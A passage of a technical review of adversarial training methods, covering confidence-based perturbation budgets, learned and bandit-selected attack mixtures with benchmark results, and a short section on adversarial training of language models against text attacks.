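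*Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the underlying idea more directly, in one-step training. The researchers sorted each batch by the network's confidence and changed the budget for one group at a time. Training remained stable with a budget of 16/255 on the most confident quarter, but the same budget on the least confident quarter could trigger the one-step collapse. In a finer test with groups of four images, halving the least confident group's budget to 4/255 raised clean accuracy by 1.1 points, PGD accuracy by 0.5 and accuracy under the CW attack, which targets the margin between logits, by 0.4. These gains are small, but they support weakening the attack on images the network gets wrong.

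The full method, distribution-aware dynamic guidance (DDG), gives confident images a perturbation budget of up to 12/255 and unconfident ones as little as 4/255. The budget formula changes so steeply with confidence rank that, in a batch of 128, only about eight images at each end of the ranking get a different budget from the rest. As printed, the formula ranks the most confident image first, which would give confident images the smaller budgets, so the code presumably reverses the ranking. DDG also adjusts the labels of misclassified images and adds a smoothness penalty.

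On CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, DDG reached 59.3% accuracy under PGD-50, almost four points more than TDAT, the method it builds on. Under AutoAttack, both scored 48.1%. The gap between PGD-50 and AutoAttack accuracy was 7.4 points for TDAT and 11.3 for DDG.

An ablation suggests that the budgets are not the main reason. Removing them lowered PGD-10 accuracy by 0.9 points and CW accuracy by 0.3. Removing the label adjustment lowered PGD-10 accuracy by 2.2 points but raised CW accuracy by 1.0. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to CW's search for the easiest wrong class.

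### Letting the attack vary

A network that is always trained against the same attack settings might learn their particular weaknesses. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *LAS-AT*, therefore train a second network, the strategy network, to choose the settings, which can include a separate budget for each image. The strategy network learns to raise the adversarial loss while the classifier learns to lower it. Li and Spratling warn that training two networks against each other could be unstable, as it often is in generative adversarial networks.

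LAS-AT's gain under AutoAttack depends on what else the training includes. In the published wide-network results that Li and Spratling collected, LAS-AT has 53.6% accuracy, barely above the 53.4% of standard PGD training. It reaches 55.5% when combined with perturbations of the network's weights, which reach 54.0% alone. In Zhao and colleagues' 18-layer comparison, the combined version had the highest AutoAttack accuracy, 49.5%, and its accuracy did not fall between its best and last epochs. AutoAttack includes attacks that the strategy network could not choose, so these results test robustness to unfamiliar attacks.

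Drawing perturbations from a random distribution also makes them more varied, but it can weaken the attack too much, as in Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir's probabilistic training, which has low accuracy against PGD.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) take a broader approach in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, mixing 21 attacks. Three limit the perturbation by different norms, including the usual limit on each value, and the other 18 make changes such as snow, blur or JPEG artefacts. When they fine-tuned a robust CIFAR-10 network on one attack after another, for three epochs each, robustness fell overall, which they attribute to drift in the network's weights. In their analysis, an update for one attack helps on average only if it is small enough, and the safe size shrinks when the attacks' gradients disagree or the loss is sharply curved.

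Their method, calibrated adversarial sampling (CAS), chooses one attack per batch. It treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit, the problem of a gambler who must find the best slot machine while playing. Each batch goes through these steps:

1. CAS rewards each attack for recent progress against it. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of the attack's loss over its last few uses, and a steeper fall earns a larger reward.
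2. It adds a reward for effects on other attacks. Suppose that the loss under blur falls from 2.0 to 1.6 between two uses, and that CAS used snow three times and fog once in between. The change in the logarithm is 0.223, so snow gets 0.167 and fog 0.056, before any importance weights. A rise in the loss would give them penalties.
3. It turns the total reward $R_v$ of attack $v$ into a score, where $N_v$ counts how often it has chosen that attack and $N$ counts all choices:
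$$\tilde R_v = e^{\alpha R_v} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{N_v}}$$
After 1,000 choices, the second term is 1.18 for an attack used ten times and 0.37 for one used 100 times, so neglected attacks get another chance.
4. It draws an attack at random, with probability proportional to the score times the attack's importance weight.
5. It updates the network with 8/9 of the loss on the resulting adversarial images and 1/9 on clean ones, then records the new loss.

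Wang, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned 18-layer networks for ten epochs and averaged the results over five runs. The table shows the average training time and the robust accuracy in percent, as a weighted average over the 21 attacks.

| Fine-tuning | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5 | 16.6 | 40.2 | – |
| One random attack per batch | 51.4 | 27.5 | 55.9 | 2,387 |
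| CAS | 51.8 | 28.0 | 57.8 | 2,408 |
| All attacks, gradients averaged | 51.5 | 27.4 | 56.3 | 47,241 |
| All attacks, conflicting gradients adjusted | 52.1 | 28.1 | 57.6 | 47,824 |

CAS is about as good as the best method that runs every attack, and it needs a twentieth of the computation. But choosing attacks at random needs just as little computation and is nearly as good on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where CAS's lead of about half a point is close to the variation between runs. Only its 1.9-point lead on SVHN is clearly larger than that variation. On CIFAR-10, reducing α from 10 to 1, which greatly weakens the influence of the rewards, lowered robust accuracy by only 0.1 points. Most of the benefit therefore comes from mixing attacks, not from how CAS sets their proportions.

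The main tests use the same 21 attacks as the training, so they don't measure robustness to new ones. A further CIFAR-10 experiment comes closer to measuring this. Wang, Wei and colleagues added the attacks to training in six groups and tested against all of them each time. Accuracy on two groups improved clearly when training included them, which suggests that training on the earlier groups had given limited protection against them. Accuracy against the three norm-limited attacks declined slightly as training included more attacks.

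Most of these attacks also make changes outside the usual budget, so a better average over them is little evidence of less overfitting to PGD, as measured by G. A mixture meant to reduce G would need attacks that search the same budget in different ways, such as targeted APGD or Square Attack.

### Language models

Work on language models reports a similar weakness. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), producing text attacks during training often takes too much computation, so developers perturb the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent pieces of text. *MixAT* (2025) reports that models trained this way remain vulnerable to stronger attacks made of real text, and that training on both kinds of attack makes them more robust. In *SecPO* (2026), none of six versions of embedding training on an eight-billion-parameter Llama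 model improved on training with a fixed set of text examples. Part of the problem may be that real text can differ from the training text by more than the embedding perturbations allow. If so, the failures resemble those of image classifiers attacked outside their training budget. A3T also raised a smaller language model's average accuracy on six tasks from 49.1% with standard adversarial training to 51.9%, but Altinisik and colleagues tested it only with perturbed embeddings, as in training.
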